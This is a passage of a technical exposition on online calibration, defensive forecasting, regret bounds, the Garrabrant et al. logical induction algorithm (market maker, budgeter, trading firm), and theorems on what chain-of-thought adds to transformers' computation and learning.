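Part of the difficulty comes from how calibration error is measured. Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, point out that the base-rate forecaster loses her perfect score if she shifts each 50% forecast by a different tiny amount. Every day then forms its own group and the error jumps to about T/2, although no user would notice the change. Smooth calibration error avoids this by weighting days with a function that changes only gradually with the forecast. Ji and Gu prove that its best achievable rate is exactly of order $\sqrt T$. They also cite a deterministic algorithm that keeps a related measure, the distance to the nearest perfectly calibrated forecasts, below $2\sqrt T+1$ on every sequence.

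Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, in *Defensive Forecasting*, had shown in a general way why a deterministic forecaster can succeed here. They replace the test with a gambler, Skeptic, who bets against the forecasts. Each day Skeptic announces a function S. If the forecast is p and the outcome is y (1 for rain, 0 for dry), his capital changes by S(p)(y − p). A large profit is evidence that the forecasts are bad.

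If S is continuous, the forecaster can always choose a p at which Skeptic gains nothing. If S(p) = 0 for some p, she announces that p. Otherwise S is positive everywhere or negative everywhere, because a continuous function cannot change sign without passing through zero. If S is positive, she announces p = 1, so that y − p is zero or negative, and if S is negative, she announces p = 0. Equivalently, she announces a fixed point of the map that sends p to p + S(p), clipped to the range from 0 to 1. Traders in logical induction must also respond continuously to prices, for a similar reason.

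To test calibration near 70%, Skeptic can bet S(p) = εI(p) times his current capital, where I is a continuous bump that equals 1 at 70% and falls to 0 a short distance away. If his capital never exceeds M times its starting value, then

$$\frac{\sum_i I(p_i)(y_i-p_i)}{\sum_i I(p_i)}\;\le\;\frac{\ln M}{\varepsilon\sum_i I(p_i)}+\varepsilon .$$

The left side is the average amount by which rain exceeded the forecasts on days with a forecast near 70%. A second account that bets the other way limits the shortfall. Suppose Skeptic divides his capital equally among 100 such accounts, two for each of 50 forecast values, betting in opposite directions. His total never grows, so no account can grow more than a hundredfold. If ε = 0.05 and the bump weights near some forecast value add up to 2,000, the average error there is below 0.1.

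This does not contradict Dawid's counterexample. Against an opponent who makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 50%, the defensive forecasts approach 50%, some from just below and some from just above. A continuous test cannot separate the two groups sharply, and neither can an observer who reads the forecasts to a fixed number of decimal places. In *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, Vovk (2007) handles discontinuous tests by smoothing them and having the forecaster randomise. With two possible outcomes, the forecaster needs to randomise between at most two forecasts.

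Vovk and colleagues also ran a simple version of the method. On 1,000 simulated fair coin tosses, its forecasts were almost the same as those of a rule based on the running frequency. The researchers then extended the sequence with 1,000 zeros followed by 1,000 ones. The defensive forecasts fell fairly quickly during the zeros, then rose during the ones but slowed around 50%.

### Passing the test without knowing anything

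A forecaster who randomises can thus be calibrated without understanding the weather. In 2003 the economist Alvaro Sandroni showed that this problem extends far beyond calibration. Foster and Hart list his result among the generalisations of Hart's proof.

Suppose a pass-or-fail test ends after a fixed number of days, depends only on the forecasts and the weather, and gives anyone who announces the true probabilities at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever those probabilities are. A forecaster who knew the rainmaker's strategy could then announce the true probabilities and pass with at least that chance. By the minimax theorem, one randomised forecasting strategy does as well against every rainmaker. The test therefore cannot exclude someone who knows nothing about the weather but uses this strategy.

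This objection is serious for a buyer who wants to identify a real expert, but it matters less to someone designing a forecasting procedure, who can choose a test that only useful forecasts will pass. A weak test lets absurd forecasts pass too. Suppose it requires only that the total number of rainy days match the sum of the forecasts. Vovk and colleagues show that a forecaster can keep the two within 1 of each other forever by announcing 100% whenever there have been more rainy days than forecast, and 0% whenever there have been fewer.

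A more demanding test, called multicalibration, requires calibration within many groups of days at once. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) describes ordinary calibration as a weak guarantee because it averages over the entire sequence. In defensive forecasting, Skeptic's bump can depend on anything known before the forecast, such as whether the day is odd or even. If it rains on every odd day and no even day, a constant forecast of 50% fails the test, and the defensive forecasts have to move towards 100% on odd days and 0% on even ones. Sandroni's argument still applies, but the ignorant forecaster can pass only by learning the pattern. However, someone has to choose the groups, and the test does not cover patterns outside them.

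Another option is to score accuracy directly, by comparing a forecaster's Brier score with those of other forecasters. A fixed pass mark would not work, because on fair coin tosses even the true probabilities score 0.25, which a forecaster who knows nothing can get on any sequence by always saying 50%. Foster and Hart's procedure, which they call calibeating, keeps a separate record for each forecast that a rival announces. In the long run, its Brier score is lower than the rival's by at least the rival's calibration score, up to a small error. If the rival were the cautious forecaster from the earlier example, the records would show that it always rained when she said 75% and never rained when she said 25%, so the procedure's own score would approach zero.

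### Competing with a set of experts

Regret bounds limit how much worse a forecaster can do than its rivals. Suppose N experts each make a prediction every round, and each prediction incurs a loss between 0 and 1. The exponential weights method gives every expert an initial weight of 1 and, after each round, multiplies each expert's weight by $e^{-\eta\ell}$, where ℓ is that expert's loss and η > 0 is a learning rate. The forecaster predicts the weighted average of the experts' predictions. With logarithmic loss and η = 1, the weight update would be Bayes' rule, but the bound below doesn't cover that case because logarithmic loss has no upper limit.

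The proof in *Online Learning* follows the total weight W, which starts at N. Let $L^*$ be the total loss of the best expert after T rounds, and L the forecaster's. The best expert's weight alone is $e^{-\eta L^*}$, so

$$\ln\frac{W_{\text{end}}}{N}\;\ge\;-\eta L^*-\ln N .$$

In each round, the ratio of the new total weight to the old is the weighted average of $e^{-\eta\ell}$ over the experts. By Hoeffding's inequality, the logarithm of that average is at most −η times the experts' weighted average loss, plus η²/8. If the loss function is convex, as squared error is, the loss of the averaged prediction is no greater than the average of the losses. Adding up the rounds gives

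$$\ln\frac{W_{\text{end}}}{N}\;\le\;-\eta L+\frac{\eta^2T}{8}.$$

Combining the two inequalities and dividing by η,

$$L-L^*\;\le\;\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The right side is smallest when $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln N/T}$, where it equals $\sqrt{(T\ln N)/2}$.

For 10,000 questions and 10 experts, η is about 0.043 and the regret is at most about 107, or 0.011 per question. With a million experts, the bound rises only to about 263. Unlike the Bayesian bounds, this bound does not require any expert to be right.

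### When outcomes arrive late

Exponential weights updates its weights after every round, so each outcome must be known before the next forecast. This is often impossible when the questions are about long computations. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, study a forecaster that predicts the results of computations too large to run and learns from the results of smaller ones. They show that when there is no limit on how long a result may take to arrive, even an optimal forecaster's average regret may not go to zero.

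For example, suppose questions come in blocks, and a fair coin toss decides whether the answer to every question in a block is yes or no. The forecaster learns the answer only when the block ends. The first block has one question, and each later block is nine times as long as all the earlier ones together. Her best forecast is always 50%, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. One expert always says yes and another always says no. At the end of each block, the expert who matched that block's answer has been right on at least 90% of all questions so far, so his score is at most 0.1. Her average regret against the better expert is therefore at least 0.15 at the end of every block, even though neither expert has any information about the coin tosses.

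Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor's remedy is to judge forecasters only on sparse subsequences of their predictions, chosen so that the outcomes are independent. In the example, that means counting one question per block. Each coin toss then counts once, and the expert who always says yes is wrong about half the time, which gives an average score near 0.5. They prove that an algorithm of this kind converges to the best possible predictions in their probabilistic setting, but their bounds on how long this takes are very weak. The example suggests why, since a million questions make up seven blocks and so provide only seven usable outcomes.

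## Logical induction: the criterion and the algorithm

In the coin-toss example, an expert looked good only because one toss determined most of its record. Logical induction avoids this problem by replacing average regret with a test of betting profits that excludes profits made by taking unlimited risks. Garrabrant and colleagues treat each probability as a price at which anyone may buy or sell a claim, and prove that a program can set prices that pass this test against every efficient betting strategy.

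### Theorems, prices and worlds

A deductive process is a program that lists theorems over a sequence of days. By day n it has listed a finite set of sentences $D_n$, and it never withdraws any. In the paper's standard example, $D_n$ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. The process could also be a database to which mathematicians submit machine-checked proofs. Deductive processes are slow, and a good reasoner should often assign high probability to a theorem long before the process lists it.

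On day n the reasoner writes down a finite list of sentences, each with a price between 0 and 1. Any sentence not on the list has price 0. A share in a sentence φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents means a probability of 75%. Garrabrant and colleagues require an explicit list to separate what a reasoner already believes from what it could work out. Most people know that 1 + 1 is even, but they have to count the ones in a long sum 1 + 1 + ⋯ + 1 before they can tell whether it is even.

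The value of a share is unclear while its sentence remains unproved, so the paper values shares in many possible worlds, where a world labels every sentence true or false. A world is plausible on day n if it makes every sentence in $D_n$ true and satisfies the rules for "and", "or" and "not". It need not satisfy any deeper logical rules, so a plausible world can make "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes" true and "4 is the sum of two primes" false, until the process lists theorems that rule this out. This weak standard is useful because a program can check it with truth tables, at least for the finitely many sentences that anyone has traded. As the list of theorems grows, fewer worlds remain plausible.

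The algorithm receives no information about what the sentences mean. In effect, its input is a series of statements such as "number 92305 or number 19666 is true". If the basic sentences described the bits of a webcam image, the same method would predict the image.

### Traders and exploitation

A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy for each day. The strategy is a formula that turns the prices, up to and including that day's, into orders for shares. A trader may order fractions of a share. It may also sell shares it does not own, and then it owes $1 per share if the sentence is true.

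Traders need not predict which sentences are true. One trader in the paper compares the price of φ with the price of "not not φ", then buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one, in an amount equal to the price difference. If the prices are 40 and 50 cents, it buys a tenth of a share for 4 cents and sells a tenth for 5 cents. The two holdings cancel in every plausible world, so the trader gains 1 cent whatever φ is about. The experts in the exponential weights method, by contrast, each had to predict every outcome.

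A trader's net worth is its cash plus the value of its shares, which depends on the world. Write $T_i$ for everything the trader bought, sold, paid and received on day i, and $W(\cdot)$ for the value of a holding in world W. The trader exploits the market if the set of numbers

$$\Bigl\{\,W(T_1+\dots+T_n)\;:\; n\ge 1,\ W \text{ plausible on day } n\,\Bigr\}$$

has a lower limit but no upper limit.

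Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, a trader buys one share every day, and the deductive process lists the theorem on day 101. After 100 purchases, the trader's net worth is −$50 in some plausible worlds and $50 in others. From day 101 onwards, the sentence is true in every plausible world, so each share is worth $1 and the trader gains 50 cents a day. By day 1,000 it is $500 ahead, having never risked more than $50, so it exploits the market.

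If the axioms never settled the sentence, the trader's possible losses would grow by 50 cents a day, so it would not exploit the market. In the coin-toss example, the expert who always said yes fails for the same reason. If it bought a share of "yes" at 50 cents for every question, each new block would put far more money at risk than the last.

The paper's other example shows that a trader can exploit the market by trading sentences that no proof will ever settle. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but settle neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys 10 shares of φ at 20 cents and 10 shares of ψ at 30 cents, for $5. The shares are worth $20 if both sentences are true, $10 if only one is, and nothing if both are false. Once the deductive process lists "φ or ψ", at least one of the sentences is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10 and the trader has gained at least $5. If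 the prices never change, the trader can exploit the market by repeating the purchase daily. A definition that paid out only on proved sentences would place no constraint on how the prices of unsettled sentences relate to each other.

*Markets are Universal for Logical Induction* considers the definition from the position of a second trader, who has a finite budget and takes the opposite side of every order the first trader places. The second trader goes broke if the first exploits the market, but can keep trading against the first forever if the first's possible gains are limited.

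### The criterion and the Dutch book

A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. A trader is efficiently computable if a program can write out its strategy for day n in time that grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as $n^2$ or $n^{10}$. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that satisfies the criterion. The main theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues is that for every deductive process, some program computes a logical inductor.

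The criterion is a weaker version of the ban on Dutch books. The person in the earlier example who gave 0.75 to a claim and 0.30 to its negation was certain to lose $5, and under the classical argument one such loss makes her irrational. A logical inductor can have prices like these for a million days and lose $5 a day, because the total loss of $5 million is finite. But it cannot have them forever, because a trader that repeated the bet would then win without limit and at no risk.

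The classical argument also allows a bookmaker to use any logical fact, while the new criterion considers only efficient traders. These traders can still use particular facts. For instance, a trader's program can contain the parity of the 87,653rd digit of π as a constant, so a logical inductor's price for "the digit is odd" must eventually approach the truth. But no program can contain all the digits, so to win bets on digit after digit, a trader needs a fast method for predicting them.

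One argument for adopting this criterion is that it implies many other desirable properties. Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that writers on logical uncertainty have wanted in a good reasoner. They designed their algorithm for only two of these, being computable and hard to exploit, and derive ten more from the criterion.

No efficient trader can exploit the program, even one with excellent methods for particular kinds of question, largely because the program receives the traders' formulas before it sets the prices.

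### The market maker

The algorithm has three parts. The first is a market maker that sets prices against a single trader. It uses the trader's formula to calculate what the trader would order at any prices, then looks for prices at which those orders cannot make a profit.

The natural approach is to raise the price of anything the trader wants to buy and lower the price of anything it wants to sell. Let V be a list of prices and $T(V)[\phi]$ the number of shares of φ that the trader orders at those prices, with sales counted as negative. The adjusted price is

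$$\text{new price of } \phi \;=\; \max\bigl(0,\ \min(1,\ V(\phi)+T(V)[\phi])\bigr).$$

Defensive forecasting uses the same adjustment for a single forecast. Here the market maker must adjust many prices together, because a change in one can affect the trader's orders for all the others. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of prices is left unchanged by the adjustment, since it applies to any continuous map from a finite-dimensional cube to itself. At these prices, the trader buys φ only if its price is already 1, because the adjustment would otherwise raise it, and sells φ only if its price is 0. Buying at $1 or selling at $0 cannot make a profit in any world.

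For example, suppose two traders trade shares of one sentence. At price p, the first orders 4(0.7 − p) shares and the second orders 1(0.2 − p). Their total order is 3 − 5p, which is zero at p = 0.6. At that price, the first trader buys 0.4 shares for 24 cents and the second sells 0.4 shares for the same amount. The price is the average of 0.7 and 0.2 with weights 4 and 1, so the trader that responds more strongly to price has more influence on it.

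Brouwer's theorem shows that a fixed point exists but not how to find it, and repeating the adjustment can fail. In the example, the adjustment sends p to 3 − 4p, cut off at 0 and 1, so a price that starts at 0.5 jumps to 1 and then alternates between 0 and 1 forever. The market maker therefore tries one list of fractions after another until it finds prices at which the trader's profit on day n is at most $2^{-n}$ dollars in every world. It needs this tolerance because the exact fixed point may not be a fraction. On day 10 the tolerance is about a tenth of a cent, and in the example any price between about 0.5995 and 0.6003 would do. The tolerances for all days add up to $1, so the trader can never be more than $1 ahead.

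*market logic i*, a later account of the same daily cycle, notes that this works even if traders are not rational in any sense and change their strategies arbitrarily from one day to the next. The market maker only has to predict the current day's orders.

### The budgeter

If the market maker treated the sum of several traders' strategies as one strategy, one trader's losses could hide another's gains. For example, if one trader won a dollar every day and another lost a dollar every day, the total would stay at zero while the first trader exploited the market.

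The budgeter prevents this by limiting each trader's losses to a budget of b dollars. Each day it calculates how much of the budget the trader would have left in each plausible world. If the day's orders could lose more than that, it scales them all down by the same factor. Suppose a trader with a budget of $5 has spent $4 on unproved sentences, leaving $1 in the worst plausible world. It now orders 10 shares of another unproved sentence at 50 cents. The order could lose $5, so the budgeter reduces it to 2 shares. From the next day on, the budgeter cancels all of this trader's orders, because its original orders would have exceeded the budget.

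If a trader's net worth stays above −b in every plausible world, the budgeter does not change its orders. Every trader that exploits the market has some lower limit on its net worth, so a large enough budget b never affects it.

The algorithm uses the theorems at this point, because the market maker's own calculation covers all worlds, plausible or not. A new proof rules out worlds and so changes how much each trader can still lose. For example, suppose the two traders above each have a budget of $1 and apply their formulas to a new sentence every day, and the deductive process settles each sentence before the next day begins. If the first sentence turns out to be true, the first trader's 0.4 shares are worth 40 cents, so it gains 16 cents and the second trader loses 16 cents. If the sentence turns out to be false, the first trader loses 24 cents and the second gains 24. The table continues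 both cases, ignoring the market maker's small tolerance.

| Sentences so far | Day | First trader can still lose | Second trader can still lose | Price that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | $1.00 | $1.00 | 0.60 |
| All true | 2 | $1.16 | $0.84 | 0.60 |
| All true | 7 | $1.96 | $0.04 | 0.67 |
| All true | 8 | $2.00 | $0 | 0.70 |
| All false | 2 | $0.76 | $1.24 | 0.60 |
| All false | 5 | $0.04 | $1.96 | 0.32 |
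| All false | 6 | $0 | $2.00 | 0.20 |

The price stays at 0.60 until one trader has almost used up its budget. That trader's orders then shrink, and the price moves to the level at which the other trader places no orders. A successful trader can place larger orders, and its opponents eventually run out of money, but the algorithm never directly rewards a trader for being right.

### The trading firm

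The third part, the trading firm, combines all efficient traders into one. It first needs a list of them, but no program can decide in general whether another program runs in polynomial time. The firm therefore pairs every program with every polynomial time limit. It runs each program for the number of steps its limit allows, and if the program has not produced a valid strategy by then, the firm places no orders for that pair. Every efficient trader appears somewhere on the resulting list.

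The trader in position k joins on day k. The firm includes a copy of it for every budget of 1, 2, 3 or more dollars, and gives the copy with budget b a weight of $2^{-k-b}$. Its combined strategy for day n is

$$F_n=\sum_{k}\sum_{b} 2^{-k-b}\,B_n^{k,b},$$

where $B_n^{k,b}$ is the strategy of trader k after the budgeter has applied budget b. The firm can calculate this sum because only n traders have joined by day n, and because all sufficiently large budgets leave a trader's orders unchanged.

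The weights limit the firm's losses but still allow unlimited gains. A copy with budget b can lose at most b dollars, and the sum of $b\,2^{-k-b}$ over all copies is 2, so the firm can never lose more than $2 in any plausible world. If some trader exploits the market, one of its copies has the same unlimited gains, and a fixed fraction of those gains is still unlimited. The firm therefore exploits the market whenever any efficient trader does.

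Including many copies also makes a failing trader lose influence gradually. Once a trader's possible loss reaches m whole dollars, the copies with budgets up to m stop trading. The remaining copies carry a fraction $2^{-m}$ of the trader's original weight, so each further dollar of possible loss halves the trader's weight, much as losses shrink an expert's weight in the exponential weights method.

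### Running the algorithm

Each day the firm combines its traders' formulas, using past prices and the theorems listed so far, and passes the result to the market maker. The market maker searches for prices at which the firm can make at most a tiny profit, and those prices are the algorithm's probabilities for that day.

The algorithm works because the market maker ensures that the firm is never more than $1 ahead in any world. If an efficient trader exploited the market, the firm would have unlimited gains, which is impossible, so no efficient trader exploits it.

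The same argument limits how much any one trader can win. The firm gains at most $1, and its other copies lose at most $2, so the copy of trader k with budget b can win at most $3\cdot 2^{k+b}$ dollars. This limit is $24,576 for trader 10 with a budget of $3, but about $3 × 10³¹ for trader 100 with the same budget, so the theorem gives almost no protection against a trader that appears late on the list.

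The algorithm's prices also come without reasons. It searches for prices that a huge mixture of traders cannot beat, and never derives the probability of one sentence from those of others by a rule that someone could inspect. In their shorter 2017 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues concede that this way of updating beliefs is not very transparent and leave open whether a more principled account is possible.

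### Why traders must be continuous

Brouwer's theorem requires continuous strategies, and without them suitable prices may not exist. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a sentence χ that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. As in Dawid's counterexample, every price is wrong by at least 50 cents. A trader who buys one share of χ if the price is below 50 cents and sells one otherwise gains the difference. If there were a new sentence of this kind every day, a trader could exploit any market this way.

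A continuous trader cannot switch so abruptly. It might buy one share at 49 cents or below, sell one share at 51 cents or above, and change its order steadily in between. At 50 cents it orders nothing, so the market maker can choose that price. In effect, continuity limits how precisely a trader can respond to prices. A trader can still approximate a sharp threshold arbitrarily closely by narrowing the range over which its order changes.

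To guarantee continuity, the paper restricts the formulas to past and current prices, fractions, addition, multiplication, taking the larger of two numbers, and a form of division that never divides by a number below 1. The paper describes this list as somewhat arbitrary. Any set of continuous formulas would do if they were quick to write down and could detect many kinds of pricing error.

### Why polynomial time

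Traders' computing time must be limited, because no computable prices can withstand every computable trader. Consider again a new sentence each day that is true exactly when its own price that day is below 50 cents. A trader with unlimited time can run the pricing program to find the price before writing its strategy. It then places a fixed order to buy or sell one share, which is continuous because it does not vary with the price. The trader gains at least 50 cents on each sentence it bets on. If it waits for the deductive process to settle each bet before making the next, it never has more than 50 cents at risk, so it exploits the market.

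The argument resembles the earlier proof that no computable predictor succeeds on every computable sequence. It also implies that a logical inductor over a theory such as Peano arithmetic must take longer than polynomial time, because otherwise an efficient trader could run it and win in the same way.

The criterion uses polynomial-time traders mostly for convenience. A trader that combines two polynomial-time calculations still runs in polynomial time, which simplifies the proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues note that the construction would also work with a stricter limit, such as time proportional to n or to $n^2$. The resulting inductor could run faster, but it would learn fewer patterns because it would have to withstand fewer traders.

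## Chain of thought: what it lets a transformer compute and learn

A trader in logical induction can compute for longer each day, as long as its running time stays within some polynomial. A transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, passes the text through only a fixed number of layers to produce each token. A chain of thought gives it more computation, because it can use each token it has written to compute the next one. Several theorems cover what a transformer can compute with a given number of written steps, and others cover when a learner can find a suitable rule from examples.

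### Why an immediate answer limits serial computation

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token. In every layer, an operation called attention lets each position collect information from earlier positions, and a small network then processes each position separately. Each layer handles all positions at once, so a longer question adds parallel work but no layers. A model with 40 layers can perform about 40 rounds of dependent calculation before it answers, whether the question has ten tokens or ten thousand.

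Complexity theorists describe this limit with circuits, which feed bits through layers of logic gates. TC0 is the class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth stays constant as the input grows and whose number of gates grows at most polynomially. The gates can be AND, OR, NOT or MAJORITY, which outputs 1 if most of its inputs are 1, and they can take any number of inputs. TC0 includes multiplying two long numbers and finding a median. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) notes that essentially all known results about transformers without a chain of thought place them inside TC0.

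Following a long list of rearrangements of five cups and deciding whether every cup ends up where it started is a problem that probably lies outside TC0. A person would do this one rearrangement at a time. Theorists widely believe, but have not proved, that no constant-depth circuit of polynomial size can do it for lists of every length. The claim that transformers cannot solve this problem without a chain depends on that conjecture.

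### What written steps add

Let n be the length of the question and t(n) the number of tokens the model may write before its answer. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, write CoT(t(n)) for the yes-or-no problems that some transformer can solve with that many steps, and prove that

$$\mathrm{TIME}(t(n))\;\subseteq\;\mathrm{CoT}(t(n))\;\subseteq\;\mathrm{SPACE}(t(n)+\log n).$$

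The left side means that a transformer that writes t(n) steps can do anything a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can do in about t(n) steps. The right side means that the transformer can solve only problems that need memory of at most about t(n) + log n. A second upper bound limits the running time to about t(n)² + n², up to logarithmic factors. The table shows what follows for different chain lengths.

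| Written steps | Example with n = 1,000 | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | about 10 | Only problems solvable with memory proportional to log n |
| Proportional to n | about 1,000 | Everything a machine with finitely many states can do in one pass, and only problems solvable with memory proportional to n |
| Any polynomial in n | 1,000,000 for n² | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

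Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of steps helps. A linear number of steps is enough for the five-cups problem, and about n² steps are enough to decide whether a path leads from one point to another in a directed network.

In the proof of the left side, each written token records one step of the Turing machine: its new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. When the machine reads a memory cell, the transformer uses attention to find the latest token that records a change to that cell. The memory bound on the right holds because a computer can simulate the transformer by storing the tokens written so far and reusing a small workspace to compute each new one.

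These results assume that the transformer computes with a precision of order log(n + t(n)) bits. The construction on the left also needs an idealised form of attention that averages equally over the best-matching positions, a rule that a position cannot attend to itself, and a slightly generalised version of the usual normalisation step. The upper bounds hold without these architectural assumptions.

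*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead keeps the precision constant, as in practice, where models typically use 16-bit or 32-bit numbers. It proves that without a chain, such transformers can solve only problems in AC0, which is TC0 without the MAJORITY gates. With T written steps, the transformers can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can. Each token gives the value of one gate, and the numbers that mark a token's position store the circuit's wiring. These numbers must change with the length of the input, so the theorem provides a separate transformer for each length.

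Their proof also explains why a very short chain adds little. Ten binary tokens allow only 1,024 chains. A circuit can try all of them in parallel, keep the one in which every token is what the transformer would have written, and read off its answer. If the chain's length is proportional to log n, the number of possible chains is polynomial in n, so the larger circuit is still in AC0. But with n binary tokens there are $2^n$ chains, and a circuit that tried them all would be too large for AC0.

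### Parity with a running total

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. A transformer reading the string 10110011 can write the parity of the bits it has read so far.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Running parity | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

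At each step, the last written token holds the previous total, attention fetches the next input bit, and the small network combines the two. The network has to handle only four cases, since the total and the bit can each be 0 or 1. A string of 8,000 bits needs more steps, but no individual step is harder. The same method works for the five cups if each token records one of their 120 possible arrangements.

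Parity is in TC0 but not in AC0, so a transformer with constant precision provably needs a chain of thought to compute parity on long strings. When precision grows, the TC0 limit doesn't rule out a direct answer.

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers to combine long lists of rearrangements of five objects. Models that answered directly mostly scored about 20%, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5, while models that wrote out the intermediate arrangements could solve the task. A third group was trained to predict the intermediate arrangements but could not write them down and read them back. It did much worse than the models that wrote them out, so the extra training labels cannot explain the whole benefit of writing out the steps.

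### How many steps a task needs

Long chains take a lot of compute, so developers would like to shorten them. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some tasks, chains can't be shortened beyond a certain point. In the paper's model, each attention head (one of several attention operations in a layer) reads only the position that matches best. Under this restriction, the chain must grow at least in proportion to the size of the input for parity, the median of a list, the middle digit of a product and finding paths in a directed network.

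These bounds are tight up to logarithmic factors. For example, a chain of order N log N steps is enough to multiply two N-digit binary numbers. Ignoring constants, that is about 10,000 steps for N = 1,000, compared with a million for the method taught in school.

The proof for parity assumes that the chain is much shorter than the input, say $\sqrt N$ tokens for N bits. A lemma shows how to fix some of the input bits, leaving most of the others free, so that every number inside the transformer depends on only a bounded number of input bits. Fixing a bounded number of further bits for each token then determines the whole chain and the answer. This fixes at most a constant times $\sqrt N$ more bits, so many bits of a long input remain free. Flipping any one of them changes the parity but not the transformer's answer, so the answer is wrong for some inputs.

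A single head can decide whether a string consists entirely of 1s by attending to a 0 anywhere in the string, so this task needs no chain of thought. The fact that a head reads only one of the N input positions is therefore not enough to show that a task needs a chain. Parity differs from the all-1s task because no single bit determines the answer.

The chain also has to carry information. Amiri and colleagues prove that if the model writes only dots before its answer, the number of dots needed to compute parity grows faster than any polynomial in the input length. In their experiments on strings of up to 500 bits, trained transformers succeeded when they wrote only about every third running total, but failed when they left out many more.

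These lower bounds concern the worst input of each length and may not hold for other kinds of attention. Some idealised transformers with softer attention compute parity with no chain at all, but in practice training rarely finds such a solution for long strings. Amiri and colleagues cite Hahn and Rofin's (2024) explanation that, because changing any bit changes the answer, the required weights lie in a very sharp minimum of the training loss, where small changes to the weights greatly increase the error.

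### Learning from worked examples

In *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) ask how many examples a learner needs. They assume that one fixed rule produces every token of every chain and that this rule is among the learner's candidates. The learner is given random questions with either the complete chains or only the final answers, and picks any candidate rule that reproduces those chains or answers.

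If the set F of candidates is finite, the learner's error rate on new questions from the same distribution is at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, once the number of examples reaches

$$m=\frac{2}{\varepsilon}\Bigl(\ln|F|+\ln\frac1\delta\Bigr).$$

For example, a model with 1,000 weights of 16 bits each has at most $2^{16000}$ settings. About 2.2 million examples guarantee an error rate of at most 1% with 99% confidence. A model with a billion such weights needs about 2.2 trillion examples for the same guarantee. The length of the chain doesn't appear in the formula, and the learner needs to see only the answers.

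For infinite sets of candidates, seeing the chains can make a large difference. The VC dimension D of a set of rules is the largest number of inputs on which the rules can produce every combination of 0s and 1s. With m examples and chains of T binary tokens, the number of ways the candidates can behave is at most

$$\left(\frac{e\,m\,T}{D}\right)^{D}\ \text{with chains},\qquad \left(\frac{e\,m\,2^{T}}{D}\right)^{D}\ \text{with answers only}.$$

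A learner who sees the chains has to consider the candidates' next tokens on only mT pieces of text. A learner who sees only the answers has to consider about $2^T$ intermediate texts that the rule might have passed through for each question. The number of examples needed grows roughly with the logarithm of these counts, so it is proportional to D log T with chains and to DT without them. If D = 10 and T = 1,000, in some cases any learner who sees only answers needs at least 5,000 of them to reliably keep its error rate below 25%.

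Seeing the chains also makes learning computationally easier. Joshi and colleagues consider rules that take a weighted sum of the last d bits and output 1 if it passes a threshold. Each token in an observed chain then gives one linear inequality on the weights, and standard methods can solve them all in polynomial time. With only the answers, no polynomial-time learner exists if a certain class of circuits is hard to learn, which would follow from the security of RSA encryption. Joshi and colleagues also construct a set of rules, using an operation that resembles attention, that can imitate any program of limited length. The number of worked examples needed to learn a program this way depends mainly on its length and hardly at all on how long it runs.

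Joshi and colleagues score only the final answer. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) is stricter and counts the whole output as wrong if any token is wrong. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) studies how the number of mistakes a learner makes depends on the length of the chain when an adversary chooses the questions and presents them one at a time.

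### What gradient descent finds

Gradient descent trains a transformer by repeatedly changing its weights a little in the direction that reduces the error. It may fail even when the examples contain enough information. Suppose the answer is the parity of the bits at ten secret positions in a 100-bit string. There are about 17 trillion possible sets of ten positions. Each random example rules out about half of the wrong sets, so about 60 examples almost certainly leave only the right one. But a guess with nine of the ten positions right still matches the answer only half the time, so the error gives gradient descent almost no indication that it is getting closer.

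If the examples include the running parity of the ten secret bits, the problem splits into ten easy ones. The first written token always equals one of the 100 input bits, and each later token combines the previous token with one more input bit. According to Amiri and colleagues, several groups, including Kim and Suzuki (2024), have proved that including intermediate steps in training helps with parity over a secret subset. These proofs don't directly explain why intermediate steps also help with ordinary parity, where the subset is always the whole string and doesn't have to be found.

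Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning*, calculate what happens after training in a very simple transformer. Its prompt contains examples of a linear function with unknown coefficients, and each written step is a revised estimate of those coefficients. Training determines a single matrix, which the model then applies again at every step. After t steps the average squared error is approximately

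$$\mathcal{E}_t\;\approx\;\mathcal{E}_\infty+K\,t^{-1/2}\,\Lambda^{t},$$

where Λ depends on the number of examples in the prompt and on the number and noisiness of the training tasks. If Λ is below 1, more steps help until the error reaches $\mathcal{E}_\infty$. If Λ is above 1, a long enough chain makes the estimate worse, because the model repeats a faulty correction.

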